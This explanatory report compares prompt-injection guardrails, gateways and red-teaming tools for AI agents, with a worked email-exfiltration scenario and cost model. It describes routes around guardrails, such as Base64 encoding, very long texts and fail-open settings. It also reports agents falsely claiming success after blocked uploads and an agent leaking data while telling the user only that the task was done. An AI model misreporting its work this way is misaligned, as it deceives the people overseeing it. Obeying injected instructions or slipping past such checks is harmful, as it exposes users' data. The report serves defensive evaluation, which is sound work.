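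That library sends each text to a separate AWS service for a verdict. Another AWS service returns scores between 0 and 1 but doesn't block anything, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. Google Cloud says that Model Armor also acts only as a detector when an application calls it directly.

A gateway can reject a request before it reaches the model and covers many applications without changes to their logic. The content it inspects depends on the product and its settings. By default, agentgateway's request check covers messages and tool results but not tool arguments. TrueFoundry offers checks before and after both model calls and MCP tool calls. Bifrost does not send files or PDFs to Model Armor, so an instruction in a PDF attachment could get through unless the application has already extracted the text.

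Guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for models and agents, can check tool calls and tool responses. Both checks are in preview and work only for agents built in the Foundry Agent Service.

A browser or endpoint component is most useful against leaks by employees, such as when someone pastes customer records into a public chatbot. Agent Security Index lists SentinelOne's Prompt Security as covering employees' use of AI and finding tools the company hasn't approved. A component on an employee's laptop has no access to what an agent does on a server.

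### One malicious email, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the email agent to answer new mail. One message contains hidden text telling the agent to send the customer list to an outside address and make a note to send copies of future invoices there. The table shows where each form of deployment could intervene.

| Step | Library with a check at every step | Gateway for model traffic | Bedrock guardrail on a model call | Foundry guardrail on an agent | Browser component |
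| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee asks the agent to answer new mail | Can check | Can check | Checks | Can check | Can check |
| Inbox tool returns the email with its hidden text | Can remove the text | Can block it on the way to the model | No check | Can check (preview) | No access |
| Model calls the email tool to send the customer list | Can cancel the call | Can block the model's answer, if it reads tool calls | No check | Can check (preview) | No access |
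| Model calls a memory tool to save the note | Can cancel the call | Can block the model's answer, if it reads tool calls | No check | Depends on whether Foundry can scan the memory tool | No access |
| Agent tells the employee it has finished | Can check | Can check | Checks | Can check | Can check |

A separate checking service can cover the same steps as the library if the application sends it every text and waits for the verdict, but each extra check adds delay. Every form of deployment can check the agent's final answer, but by then the customer list has already leaked.

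The Bedrock guardrail could check the email if the developer put the email's text into the prompt instead of returning it as a tool result. With InvokeModel calls, the developer must also wrap the untrusted text in special tags. AWS warns that the prompt-attack filter does nothing without them.

A guardrail that can inspect a tool call may still fail to recognise it as harmful. Model Armor inspects each prompt and response separately and keeps no history of the conversation, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, so it can't compare the outgoing email with what the employee asked for. It also doesn't decode Base64, so an encoded instruction could pass even where Model Armor checks the email.

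### Ways around the guardrail

Even within one cloud platform, some ways of calling a model don't support guardrails. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows that guardrails don't work with the bedrock-mantle endpoint or with some models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A request to one of these models fails if it names a guardrail but succeeds without one, so a developer in a hurry could fix the error by deleting the guardrail. The safer fix is to call AWS's separate checking operation, ApplyGuardrail, which works with any model.

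An administrator can make a guardrail compulsory for all Bedrock model calls in a company's accounts, as described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. The "Comprehensive" setting checks everything, whether or not the developer has tagged it. A compulsory guardrail applies even if a developer forgets to add it, but it doesn't cover a team that calls another provider's model with its own key.

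A gateway has the same weakness. The company can keep the model keys only on the gateway and block direct connections from its application servers to model providers. To test this, someone can try to call a model directly from one of those servers and check that the call fails.

Settings can also remove protection. In Foundry, an agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its model, so an agent given looser checks than its model runs with only the looser ones. WSO2's gateway also has an optional mode that fails open, letting traffic through unchecked when the Bedrock service is unavailable.

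Limits on volume and length also affect what a tool can stop. Google Cloud allows 1,200 Model Armor queries a minute per project by default. An agent that needs 40 checks per task would use up this quota at 30 tasks a minute, and further checks would return errors. If a text is longer than 65,536 tokens and the injection filter has not found a match, the filter reports that it skipped detection. An application that blocks only when it receives a match would let the text through, so an attacker could try hiding an instruction in a very long email thread.

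### Differences between four products

The table compares three cloud products with Prompt Guard, Meta's downloadable classifier. The language figures for the first two products come from AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* and an older version of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*.

| | Bedrock Guardrails | Azure Prompt Shields | Model Armor | Prompt Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
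| Models covered | Most Bedrock models; any model through the checking services | In Foundry, the models Azure sells, except audio models | Any model through the API; only Gemini through the model platform | Any model |
| Tool traffic | Only if the application sends it separately | Calls and responses in Foundry agents (preview) | Calls and responses through supported gateways or Google's MCP servers | Whatever the application sends it |
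| Languages for attack detection | About 80 in the Standard tier, 3 in Classic | 8 trained and tested; others may work less well | Several, with multi-language detection turned on | Depends on the version |
| Location | Selected AWS Regions | Selected Azure regions | Selected regions, or the EU or US as a whole | The company's own machines |

AWS says its guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages. Language support can differ between filters in the same product. For example, AWS lists Zulu, one of the languages BELLS-O used to disguise requests, as supported for blocking forbidden topics but not for detecting prompt attacks.

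An early preview version of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* allowed up to 10,000 characters for the prompt and the same for documents. It returned an error for anything longer, which is easier for developers to notice than a skipped check. The limit may have changed since.

### Where the text goes

A company that uses a hosted guardrail has to send the supplier the text it wants checked, which may include customers' emails. Google Cloud says Model Armor processes this text in memory and then discards it, unless the company turns on logging, which can store extracts.

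The check may also run in a different place from the application. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* says that the Standard tier, which detects attacks more reliably than Classic, uses cross-Region inference, so AWS may run the check in a Region other than the one the application called. A company with strict rules on data location may have to choose between better detection and a fixed processing location. The newer InvokeGuardrailChecks service is available in seven Regions, of which only Stockholm is in the European Union.

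A gateway that runs on a company's own servers may still send text elsewhere. The plugin described in Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* works with self-hosted gateways but sends prompts and answers to Google for checking.

### Testing a claim of flexible deployment

Vendors often advertise "flexible deployment", which is too vague to compare. A buyer can break it down into features and test each one.

A buyer can test whether a guardrail is self-hosted by cutting it off from the internet and checking that it still returns verdicts. To test whether it depends on one model supplier, they can run the same attacks on an agent with two suppliers' models. Model Armor would pass this second test when called through its API, but its built-in connection to Google's model platform covers only Gemini models, and only when they don't stream their answers.

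Adjustable thresholds need a test too, because the setting names are confusing. "High" in Model Armor flags only text that is almost certainly an attack, while "High" in Bedrock means the most filtering. Microsoft gives contradictory descriptions of Foundry's "Low" setting for content such as hate speech, saying that it flags everything from low severity upwards and that it is "least restrictive". Running a small set of labelled examples at each setting shows whether detections and false alarms rise or fall.

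Observe-only mode, which records verdicts without blocking, lets a company measure false alarms on its own traffic before they affect anyone. Bedrock offers it as "Detect (no action)". In Model Armor it is called "Inspect only", but it records nothing useful unless the customer also turns on Google's logging service. Foundry offers it for models but not for agents, so a company that wants to test the checks on an agent there before enforcing them would have to run them separately on copies of its traffic.

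To test log export, the buyer can send a marked attack and check that it appears in their own security system with the time, score and guardrail version. They should also check the exported logs for personal data. When a Bedrock guardrail masks a name or email address in an answer, its trace still contains the original, and AWS tells customers to keep the trace out of ordinary logs.

### Hosted tools that change and self-hosted tools that don't

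A hosted guardrail can improve without any work by the customer. According to an older version of Google Cloud's documentation, Model Armor's injection filter had a limit of 2,000 tokens, and longer text reduced its accuracy without causing an error. The limit is now over 30 times higher, and the service reports when it skips a text.

Updates can also make a product worse for a particular customer. An update probably caused the rise in Lakera Guard's false alarms in BELLS-O.

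Version pinning, which keeps an application on one version of a guardrail, is meant to prevent such surprises. But a version in Bedrock is a snapshot of the guardrail's configuration, according to AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*, and saving the configuration does not necessarily freeze the detection model. A buyer should ask the vendor whether a version number fixes the model or only the settings. Pinning can also be off by default, as in MuleSoft's gateway, which uses the editable draft of a Bedrock guardrail unless the customer enters a version number.

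A company that hosts its own classifier can keep the same model file for years, so an old test result remains valid for the same kind of traffic. But the classifier will miss new styles of attack until someone installs a better version, and its developers may stop releasing new versions, as happened with LLM Guard. If the model is public, attackers can also practise on a copy.

A company with staff to test and install upgrades can get the benefits of both hosted and self-hosted tools by keeping a self-hosted model at a fixed version and replacing it on a schedule. Without such staff, a hosted tool is probably safer, as long as someone regularly runs a private test set through it to catch changes.

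### What happened when researchers combined several policies

Several layers of protection should help if one layer catches what another misses. But *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, November 2026) found that an added layer can reopen a path that another layer had closed.

They gave a programming agent small tasks, some of which required it to upload a report to an approved service. In some attacks, text hidden in a project file told the agent to include a secret in the upload. The researchers combined three controls:

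- a guardrail that checked each proposed tool call, including its destination but not the content of an upload
- a sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running tools, with no network access and with protected files locked against changes
- a mediator, which is a program outside the sandbox that sent approved uploads on the agent's behalf

They measured harm by checking what had reached the test servers and which files had changed, without relying on the controls' own logs. These results are from their largest test, which had 300 runs.

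| Set-up | Attack runs that caused harm | Ordinary runs completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added controls | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guardrail | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guardrail, sandbox and mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets in uploads | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but it also blocked every ordinary task that needed an upload. The mediator made those tasks possible again but also sent out secrets, because the guardrail had approved the destination without checking the content. An email agent allowed to send any message to a known supplier would have the same weakness, because it could send that supplier the customer list.

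The last set-up blocked any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. In both failures, the agent sent the secret value without the label before it, so no complete line matched. In a separate test, Base64-encoded secrets also got past this check in both runs.

Singh and Srinivasa repeated the experiment with an existing guardrail, SafeAgents, and an existing sandbox, OpenShell. They left 12 of the 80 runs unscored because SafeAgents' judge returned no usable verdict. Among the valid attack runs, harm occurred in 4 of 8 with SafeAgents alone, none of 12 with OpenShell alone, none of 9 with both, and 2 of 7 with both plus the mediator. Adding the guardrail to the sandbox had no measurable benefit in this test. In the two leaks through the mediator, SafeAgents' first-stage scanner found nothing suspicious, so the judge never received the call.

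These tests ran each task only twice per setup, using one locally run model and hand-written attacks that did not adapt. They show how a combination can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real company.

A stricter content rule worked better after some adjustment. The researchers allowed the mediator to send only a fixed public message, in four exact forms. This blocked both attacks. It also blocked both ordinary uploads, because the agent had written the line break as a backslash and the letter "n". When the researchers accepted other ways of writing the same message, both ordinary uploads went through and both attacks still failed. An email agent writes something different each time, so a rule this narrow would suit only standard messages, such as receipts.

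The first version of the rule blocked four uploads, and after each one the agent claimed to have published the report. A company testing a combination of controls has to check what reached the recipient, because the agent's account may be false.

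## When does live blocking help more than testing before release?

Live blocking helps more when a company can't yet remove a weakness, or when it faces attacks that its tests did not include. Testing helps more when the weakness has a cause that developers can fix, such as an agent's permission to email anyone, or when attackers are likely to adapt to the guardrail. Using both is not always worth the money. In the cost example later in this section, developers have already fixed the application's main weaknesses. Adding a guardrail then saves $25,000 a month if it works well, but loses $15,000 a month if attackers learn to get past it.

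### How a red-teaming tool works

Most red-teaming tools have five parts. An attack source supplies hostile prompts, a target connection delivers them to the application, and a judge decides whether each attack worked. A loop repeats or improves the attacks, and a report lists the ones that succeeded. The table compares three free tools, based on NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, Promptfoo's *Architecture* and Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT.

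| Part | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack source | More than 190 probes, each looking for one kind of failure | Stored prompts and jailbreak templates, plus converters that can, for example, turn text into a Word document | Plugins that write attacks for one kind of weakness, and strategies that disguise or deliver them |
| Target | Models, web services and Python functions | Models, web services and file storage | More than 30 types, including web services and browser sessions |
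| Judge | Detectors, which include word searches and classifiers | Scorers, often a language model | Detectors and a language model |
| Loop | Five replies per prompt by default; some probes adapt | Attacks of one or many messages | New attempts until one succeeds or the tool reaches its limit |
| Report | Failure rates, a full log and a list of successful attacks | Stored conversations and scores | Weakness, severity, attack route and suggested fixes |

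To test the email agent with Promptfoo, a developer first describes the agent's purpose, which guides the attacks. One plugin tries to trick the agent into opening data outside its scope, for example by asking for another salesperson's files. If the agent refuses, Promptfoo uses the refusal to write a follow-up, perhaps from someone claiming to be the salesperson's manager. Promptfoo's cloud service generates these attacks, so a company should check which details of its system it sends there.

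Testing for indirect injection takes an extra step because the tool has to plant the attack in something the agent will read. PyRIT can place a document in a storage account and then prompt the application to use it. OWASP recommends adding the document through the normal upload route and confirming that the application's search finds it before testing whether the model follows its instructions. Otherwise, the attack may fail only because the document never reached the model.

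A security tool's default settings may leave out the attacks that matter most for an agent. garak's Agent Breaker probe can query an agent for a list of its tools, look for weaknesses in each one, and make up to five attempts per tool, adjusting after earlier failures. But the probe is off by default, according to garak's reference pages, so a standard scan of the email agent would not include it.

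### When the judge is wrong

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, showed that a tool's reported attack success rate can depend heavily on its judge. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and scored the answers twice, once with garak's default detectors, most of which search for fixed words or patterns, and once with a language model, Grok 4.1. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of answers in six.

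To estimate which judge was right, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, check the answers in those 22 categories. Its verdicts matched a human's on 93% of a sample of 200. The table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-5.2.

| Attack category | Default detectors | Grok 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Writing malware | 21% | 95% |
| "DAN" jailbreaks | 66% | 92% |
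| Replaying training text | 88% | 79% |
| All 22 categories | 72% | 89% |

Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge can shift a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points. A better judge doesn't have to cost much. Generating the models' answers cost about $15 per scan, and having Grok judge all of them added $5.25. Using Grok only in the categories where it helped most added $1.66 and still raised accuracy to 88.6%.

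The study used garak 0.13.2, and the current version is 0.18.0, so some detectors may have improved. The garak developers now publish error rates for detectors they have tested on labelled answers, but garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* says they haven't tested every detector.

Language models also make mistakes as judges. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), by a member of PyRIT's team, describes judges that marked off-topic replies as harmful and missed harmful content wrapped in polite disclaimers. Microsoft's red team and outside experts therefore labelled several hundred examples by hand, and PyRIT can show a judge's measured accuracy beside its results.

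A mistaken verdict can also end a test too soon. Many of PyRIT's longer attacks stop as soon as the judge reports success, so a false success can stop the tool before it sends a message that would have exposed a real weakness.

When few attacks succeed, a judge can report more false successes than real ones, for the same reason that most of a guardrail's alarms can be false. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 attempts, of which 20 succeed, and its judge flags 90% of the successes but also 5% of the failures. The report will list 18 real successes and 49 false ones. Someone has to check each finding, preferably against the record of tool calls or the contents of the attacker's mailbox.

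### What four tools found in the same applications

The fairest way to compare red-teaming tools is to count confirmed findings rather than the successes each tool reports. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at the National University of Singapore compared PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam this way. They set up ten open-source agent applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a trading agent, and wrote 46 scenarios, each with a security rule that the tool had to get the agent to break.

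In one shop scenario, for example, the attacker can only post a product review. The attack counts as a success only if the shopping agent sends out an email containing real customer data. Separate code checks this instead of relying on the red-teaming tool's report.

Each tool had 138 runs, three per scenario. It could send up to ten messages directly to the agent, but had only one try when planting an attack in other content.

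| Tool | Runs with a confirmed violation | Scenarios with at least one | Mean time per run | Mean tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyRIT | 35 of 138 | 15 of 46 | 120 s | 12,100 |
| Dreadnode | 35 of 138 | 15 of 46 | 68 s | 18,400 (estimate) |
| Promptfoo | 35 of 138 | 14 of 46 | 133 s | 18,800 |
| DeepTeam | 29 of 138 | 12 of 46 | 123 s | 19,400 |
| All four | 134 of 552 | 18 of 46 | – | – |

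The 134 successful runs produced only 18 distinct findings, which is the more important number for a developer. Running a second tool adds little here. PyRIT and Dreadnode together found 17 of the 18, Promptfoo added one, and DeepTeam added none. Each finding that Dreadnode or Promptfoo added to PyRIT's came from a single successful run, so more runs of PyRIT might have found them too.

Seven scenarios ended in a violation in all 12 runs, while four did so in only one. A tester who runs each attack once or twice will therefore miss some real weaknesses.

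garak reports repeated attempts in a useful way. If each of five prompts succeeds in one of its five replies, the ordinary success rate is 20%, but every prompt has worked at least once. garak's *Reporting* calls this second figure hit@5, which is 100% here. It is closer to the risk from someone who keeps trying. Scores from different probes are not on a common scale, however, and garak's *FAQ* warns against comparing them.

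At GPT-4.1 mini's prices, PyRIT's tokens cost at most about two cents per run, so all 138 runs would cost under $3 and take about 4.6 hours. Dreadnode's average time was lower, largely because of one application where it took 24 seconds per run and the other tools took at least nine minutes. Connecting a tool, confirming its findings and fixing the causes probably cost far more than the tokens. Zhou and colleagues had to write an adapter for each tool so that the tool could reach the applications' messages, reviews and invoices.

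No tool succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving the banking assistant, the smart home or the agent that manages servers. In 13 of these, the attack had to go into content the agent would read, such as an invoice or a web page, so the tool had only one try per run. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a result does not show that the agent is secure.

In one banking run, Promptfoo wrote a note on an invoice telling the assistant to pay the attacker instead of the supplier. The assistant chose the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm. The test ended there and counted as a failed attack, but a busy employee might have approved the payment.

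The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the attacking models were all from OpenAI's GPT series. The 25% success rate is weak evidence of how stronger models would perform, because a stronger agent might resist more of these attacks and a stronger attacker might find more weaknesses.

### Repairing a cause or blocking an attack

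A test can lead developers to a fault that a guardrail would have trouble recognising. In another of Zhou and colleagues' case studies, an office assistant could message a private agent that held a confidential memo about a takeover bid. Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee and asked the assistant for the figures. The assistant refused at first, but accepted Promptfoo's claim in the fourth message that the project lead had given approval on Slack. Promptfoo then told it to contact the private agent. The assistant requested the figures without mentioning who wanted them, and the private agent handed over all three.

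To block this conversation, a guardrail would have to work out that the claim of approval was false, or that the employee had no right to the figures. Developers can instead fix the cause by having the private agent check the rights of the person behind each request. But a short test could easily have missed the fault. In the main comparison, Promptfoo did not find it in any of its three runs on this scenario.

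Restricting permissions can also protect against attacks that nobody tested. Mikhalev (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evals*, gave six small models the same 15 office tasks, some involving reports with hidden instructions. Each model acted on between 0 and 6 of the 12 hidden instructions. No email left the company, because the tool server blocked every outside address.

The model that ignored all 12 hidden instructions still tried 18 times to send email outside the organization, because users had asked it to. A test that measured only resistance to injections would have missed these attempts. But Mikhalev's restriction still allowed one model to send 17 emails to colleagues nobody had named, and a sales team that writes to customers couldn't use such a rule at all.

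The tool server's refusal is also a form of live blocking, but it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In the table below, as in the cost example, permission changes count as fixes, and "guardrail" means a detector that has to tell attacks from legitimate requests.

| | Testing and fixing before release | Live blocking with a guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaknesses | Developers can remove the ones they find | They remain in the application |
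| New attacks | A fix helps if the attack relies on the same cause | The guardrail may catch them |
| Mistakes | Testers miss a weakness or spend time on a false finding | An attack gets through, or a legitimate user can't finish a task |
| Delay for users | None from the test itself | Some on every check that users wait for |
| When results go out of date | The model, prompt, tools or permissions change | The traffic changes, or attackers find wording that works |

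A company that can't change an application, perhaps because a supplier controls it, may only be able to block attacks on it. A guardrail is also useful while developers work on a fix. Fixing the cause is better when the agent has a permission it never needs, because removing that permission doesn't affect legitimate users.

### What three defences added to a strong model

A guardrail adds less when the model already resists most attacks. After correcting the harness faults described earlier, Shaw tested three defences on GPT-5.6 Terra with 43 attacks and 52 legitimate tasks. The argument checker rejects dangerous database commands, file paths and email addresses. The tool router identifies the user's task and gives the agent only the tools needed for it. The model judge compares each tool call with the user's request.

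| Defence | Successful attacks | 95% interval for attack success | Legitimate tasks not completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 0.4–12.1% | 4 of 52 (7.7%) |
| Argument checker | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 0.4–12.1% | 3 of 52 (5.8%) |
| Tool router | 0 of 43 (0%) | 0–8.2% | 3 of 52 (5.8%) |
| Model judge | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 0.4–12.1% | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |

The model judge gave no measurable security gain. Shaw reports its false-rejection rate as 11.5%, but this includes every legitimate task in which the agent failed to use all the necessary tools. Four tasks failed even with no defence, so the judge appears to have added only two failures, or about four percentage points. It also blocked 6% of legitimate tool calls and did not block the one attack that worked.

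Shaw warns that 43 attacks are too few to rank the defences, and none of the differences in attack success is statistically significant. Only one attack succeeded without a defence, so even a perfect guardrail could have prevented only one. The smallest difference that would be significant at the usual 5% level is six successes without a defence and none with a defence. If the true success rate without a defence is 2.3%, testers would need about 260 attacks per set-up to expect six successes. The attacks were also fixed rather than adaptive.

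In the one successful attack, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that the requested task was complete. A company that relies on its agent's reports would not have noticed.

### A monthly cost comparison

This example uses invented figures to compare live blocking with testing before release. An application receives 1,000,000 requests a month, 100 of which are attacks. Without any defence, 20% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $10,000. The guardrail detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, and each false alarm costs $2. Fixes made after testing reduce the attack success rate to 5%.

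With *d* for the guardrail's detection rate, *f* for its false-positive rate and *s* for the share of attacks that succeed when the guardrail misses them, the monthly cost is:

cost = 100 × (1 − *d*) × *s* × $10,000 + 999,900 × *f* × $2

| Defence | Expected successful attacks | Loss from attacks | False alarms | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Fixes | 5 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 plus testing and fixes |
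| Guardrail | 2 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Both | 0.5 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 plus testing and fixes |
| Guardrail, adaptive attackers | 18 | $180,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Both, adaptive attackers | 4.5 | $45,000 | $20,000 | $65,000 plus testing and fixes |

In the last two rows, attackers have adapted to the guardrail and cut its detection rate to 10%. That rate is pessimistic but realistic, given how often Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past the detectors they tested.

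If we ignore the cost of testing and fixes, the guardrail alone is cheaper than fixes alone only if it detects more than 85% of attacks. If testing and fixes cost $20,000 a month, that threshold falls to 75%. While the company waits for the fixes, a guardrail that detects 90% of attacks saves $160,000 a month.

Once the fixes are in place, the guardrail has to detect at least 40% of attacks to cover the cost of its false alarms. At 10% detection, it prevents $5,000 of losses but its false alarms cost $20,000, so the company would do better with the fixes alone.

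How much the fixes save also depends on the guardrail. They save $150,000 a month without a guardrail, $15,000 with one that detects 90% of attacks, and $135,000 if attackers reduce that detection rate to 10%. A company that overestimates its guardrail's detection rate will therefore spend too little on testing.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- The number of attacks stays the same whatever defence the company uses.
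- Attacks that the guardrail misses are as likely to succeed as those it catches, both before and after the fixes.
- Adaptive attackers get better at avoiding the guardrail but not at getting around the fixes.
- Every successful attack costs the same, and so does every false alarm.
- The guardrail itself costs nothing to run, and its delay does no harm.

The last assumption matters least, because checking a million short prompts would cost at most about $1,400 at the prices given earlier. The assumption about missed attacks could change the decision. If the guardrail misses all five attacks that still work after the fixes, using both the guardrail and the fixes costs $70,000, $20,000 more than the fixes alone.

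A false alarm might cost $2 in a support worker's time to release the blocked message. If each one cost more than about $18, perhaps because customers gave up on their purchases, the guardrail would cost more than it saved, even with 90% detection and no fixes.

The model's own resistance to attacks can change the result just as much. If only 2.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence, as in Shaw's test, the company would lose $23,000 a month without a guardrail and $22,300 with one. At 12.1%, the top of Shaw's interval, it would lose $121,000 without a guardrail and about $32,000 with one. The company therefore can't use Shaw's test to decide whether to buy the guardrail.

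The averages also don't show the risk of a single very expensive attack. If one successful attack could expose every customer's records, a company might accept a higher average cost to make that less likely.

### Blocked attacks as tests, and findings as rules

Live traffic contains attacks that the company's testers didn't think of. When the email agent's guardrail blocks a suspicious message, someone has to confirm that it is an attack. They can then remove any personal data and replay the message on a test copy of the agent with the guardrail off. If the agent obeys the message, developers can look for the cause. Even if it refuses, the message is worth keeping to test later models, which might obey it.

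False alarms are also useful test cases. If the guardrail blocked a customer who asked about a phishing email, that message belongs in the set of legitimate requests that every new version has to let through.

The guardrail's log contains only the attacks it caught, so tests built from it alone would leave out the kinds of attacks it misses. The company should also look for missed attacks in customer complaints and in records of what the agent sent out. Those records would have revealed the theft that Shaw's agent didn't report.

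Test findings can become live rules just as quickly. Suppose a test shows that the email agent will send the customer list to someone writing from a lookalike address. That afternoon, the company could start holding any outgoing email with a customer list attached until an employee approves it. Developers could then remove the agent's access to the full list, which might take weeks if other features depend on it.

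The company should test the rule separately from the model, because a model that refuses to make a harmful call leaves the rule untested. OWASP recommends sending crafted tool calls straight to the system that controls access. Mikhalev did something similar by hiding the address restriction from one model, which then tried 37 times to send email to outside addresses, and the tool server blocked every attempt.

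After the permanent fix, the tester should repeat the original attack with the temporary rule off to check that the fix works without it. A second run with every live control on shows whether the whole application still does its legitimate work. OWASP also recommends testing with the same model versions, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, and listing any untested threats.

*Red teaming*, a guide for developers who use the Strands Agents toolkit, recommends keeping successful attacks as a regression suite that the team can rerun whenever it changes the model or adds a tool.

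## How can a vendor's claims be checked?

Lakera advertises a false-positive rate as low as 0.1 to 0.2%, but BELLS-O measured 20.3% for Lakera Guard on undisguised requests. Both figures can be accurate because the tests differed. Goehausen and Sousa, who built the rival product Gate AI, traced the low figure to an internal Lakera benchmark on which the guardrail had been calibrated as it would be for an individual customer. BELLS-O used its own prompts and Lakera's default policy.

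A buyer can ask five questions about any figure of this kind.

| Question | Answer for Lakera's 0.1–0.2% | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which attacks or messages? | Difficult content-moderation cases | The rate may be very different for emails or program code |
| Which threshold? | One calibrated for each customer | The default settings may not give the same rate |
| Whose data? | Lakera's | Outsiders can't check how hard the cases are or whether the guardrail trained on similar ones |
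| Which version? | The autumn 2025 release | Updates can change the rate in either direction |
| Who paid? | Lakera | A vendor can choose which results to publish |

### Leaderboards run by vendors

GuardionAI sells a guardrail called ModernGuard and publishes a *Prompt Security Leaderboard* on which ModernGuard comes first. The ranking uses F1.

| Guardrail | F1 | Detection | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
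| ModernGuard | 86.3% | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 43.0% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Google Model Armor | 18.7% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 10.8% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

Four other products, including Lakera Guard and Prompt Guard 2, hold places five to eight without any scores.

F1 is a poor basis for this ranking because the products have very different false-positive rates. The published precision figures imply that nearly 60% of the test messages were attacks. On that mix, a guardrail that flagged every message would have an F1 of about 74% and rank second. On the live day described earlier, with 100 attacks among 100,000 prompts, ModernGuard would catch about 85 attacks and raise 16,300 false alarms, while AWS's guardrail would catch about 6 attacks and raise 300 false alarms. ModernGuard might still detect the most attacks if all four products had the same false-positive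 rate, but readers can't check this because GuardionAI gives results at only one threshold for each product.

Three of these products also appear in Sendín's Dutch test for ML6, with very different results. The table gives detection rates followed by false-positive rates.

| Guardrail | GuardionAI's test | ML6's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Azure | 27.9% / 2.4% | 63.8% / 10.9% |
| Google Model Armor | 10.7% / 4.7% | 84.6% / 15.5% |
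| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% / 0.3% | 32.7% / 6.9% |

The two tests used different settings and different prompts. GuardionAI turned on only the filters for injections and jailbreaks, while Sendín left the products at or near their defaults. Some of GuardionAI's attacks also build up over several messages, which makes them hard for Model Armor to detect because it checks each message separately. These differences don't show which test is closer to a particular buyer's traffic.

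In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also ranked their own company's product first. They compared DKnownAI Guard with guardrails from AWS, Azure and Lakera, and report that it detected 96.5% of threats with a 9.6% false-positive rate. It led on both measures, so a more sensitive threshold can't explain its ranking, but the choice of messages and labels could. The test mixes attacks on agents with requests for harmful content, and human annotators decided which messages were threats. A guardrail trained on the same definitions the annotators used would have an advantage. A 9.6% false-positive rate would also mean about 9,600 false alarms on the live day.

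### Gate AI's single threshold

Goehausen and Sousa's evaluation of Gate AI is also a vendor's test of its own product, but it deals with the threshold problem much better. They used 16 public datasets with 12,111 prompts and applied one threshold to all of them, chosen to keep false positives across the whole collection to at most 1%. At that threshold, Gate AI detected 95.4% of attacks with 1.0% false positives. At a threshold of 0.5, it detected 98.9% with 4.2% false positives. Publishing both results lets buyers see how many more false positives come with the higher detection rate.

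To compare Gate AI with a rival, Goehausen and Sousa looked up the rival's published score and false-positive rate on a dataset, then adjusted Gate AI's threshold to match that false-positive rate on the same dataset. For example, in an outside study, Lakera Guard had an F1 of 82.3% on the deepset collection with 0.7% false positives. At the same false-positive rate, Gate AI's F1 was 88.7%.

Only two of the seven comparisons with Lakera Guard match false-positive rates in this way. For three others, the outside study gave no false-positive rate, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate AI's rate to 1%. The other two use datasets of only harmless prompts, so the false-positive rate is the result being compared.

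Matching also means choosing a threshold on the same prompts used to compute the score, which Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge slightly overstates Gate AI's performance. Fitting the threshold to one dataset can change the score considerably. On BIPIA, a set of indirect injections, Gate AI had an F1 of 80.2% at the single threshold and 91.9% at one chosen for that dataset, where it raised no false alarms. A customer can't fit the threshold to attacks that haven't arrived yet, so the lower figure is the better guide. With that score, Gate AI ranked seventh of 16 on BIPIA, although it came first on eight of the 15 datasets with a ranking.

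The training data may matter more than the threshold. The main results come from five-fold cross-validation, so Gate AI was trained on about four-fifths of the collection and tested on the rest. The tools it was compared with may never have been trained on some of these datasets. Fomin's classifiers did much worse on datasets that were new to them, and Gate AI might too. Goehausen and Sousa held out whole datasets in a separate check, and Gate AI scored well below the average on one built around role-play.

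Goehausen and Sousa did not rerun the rivals' products. Some of Lakera Guard's figures come from papers published in 2024, and the product has changed since. The version of Gate AI sold to customers differs from the one in the paper because it has had extra training on internal data. Goehausen and Sousa add that the public datasets have almost certainly entered the training data of the language models that modern detectors build on. They did not test attackers who adapt to Gate AI, or attacks stored in an agent's memory to take effect later.

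The paper therefore doesn't establish that Gate AI beats the current versions of its rivals on unfamiliar messages. To find out, an independent tester would have to run all the products on new data, with thresholds chosen beforehand.

### What no successes in 720 attempts can show

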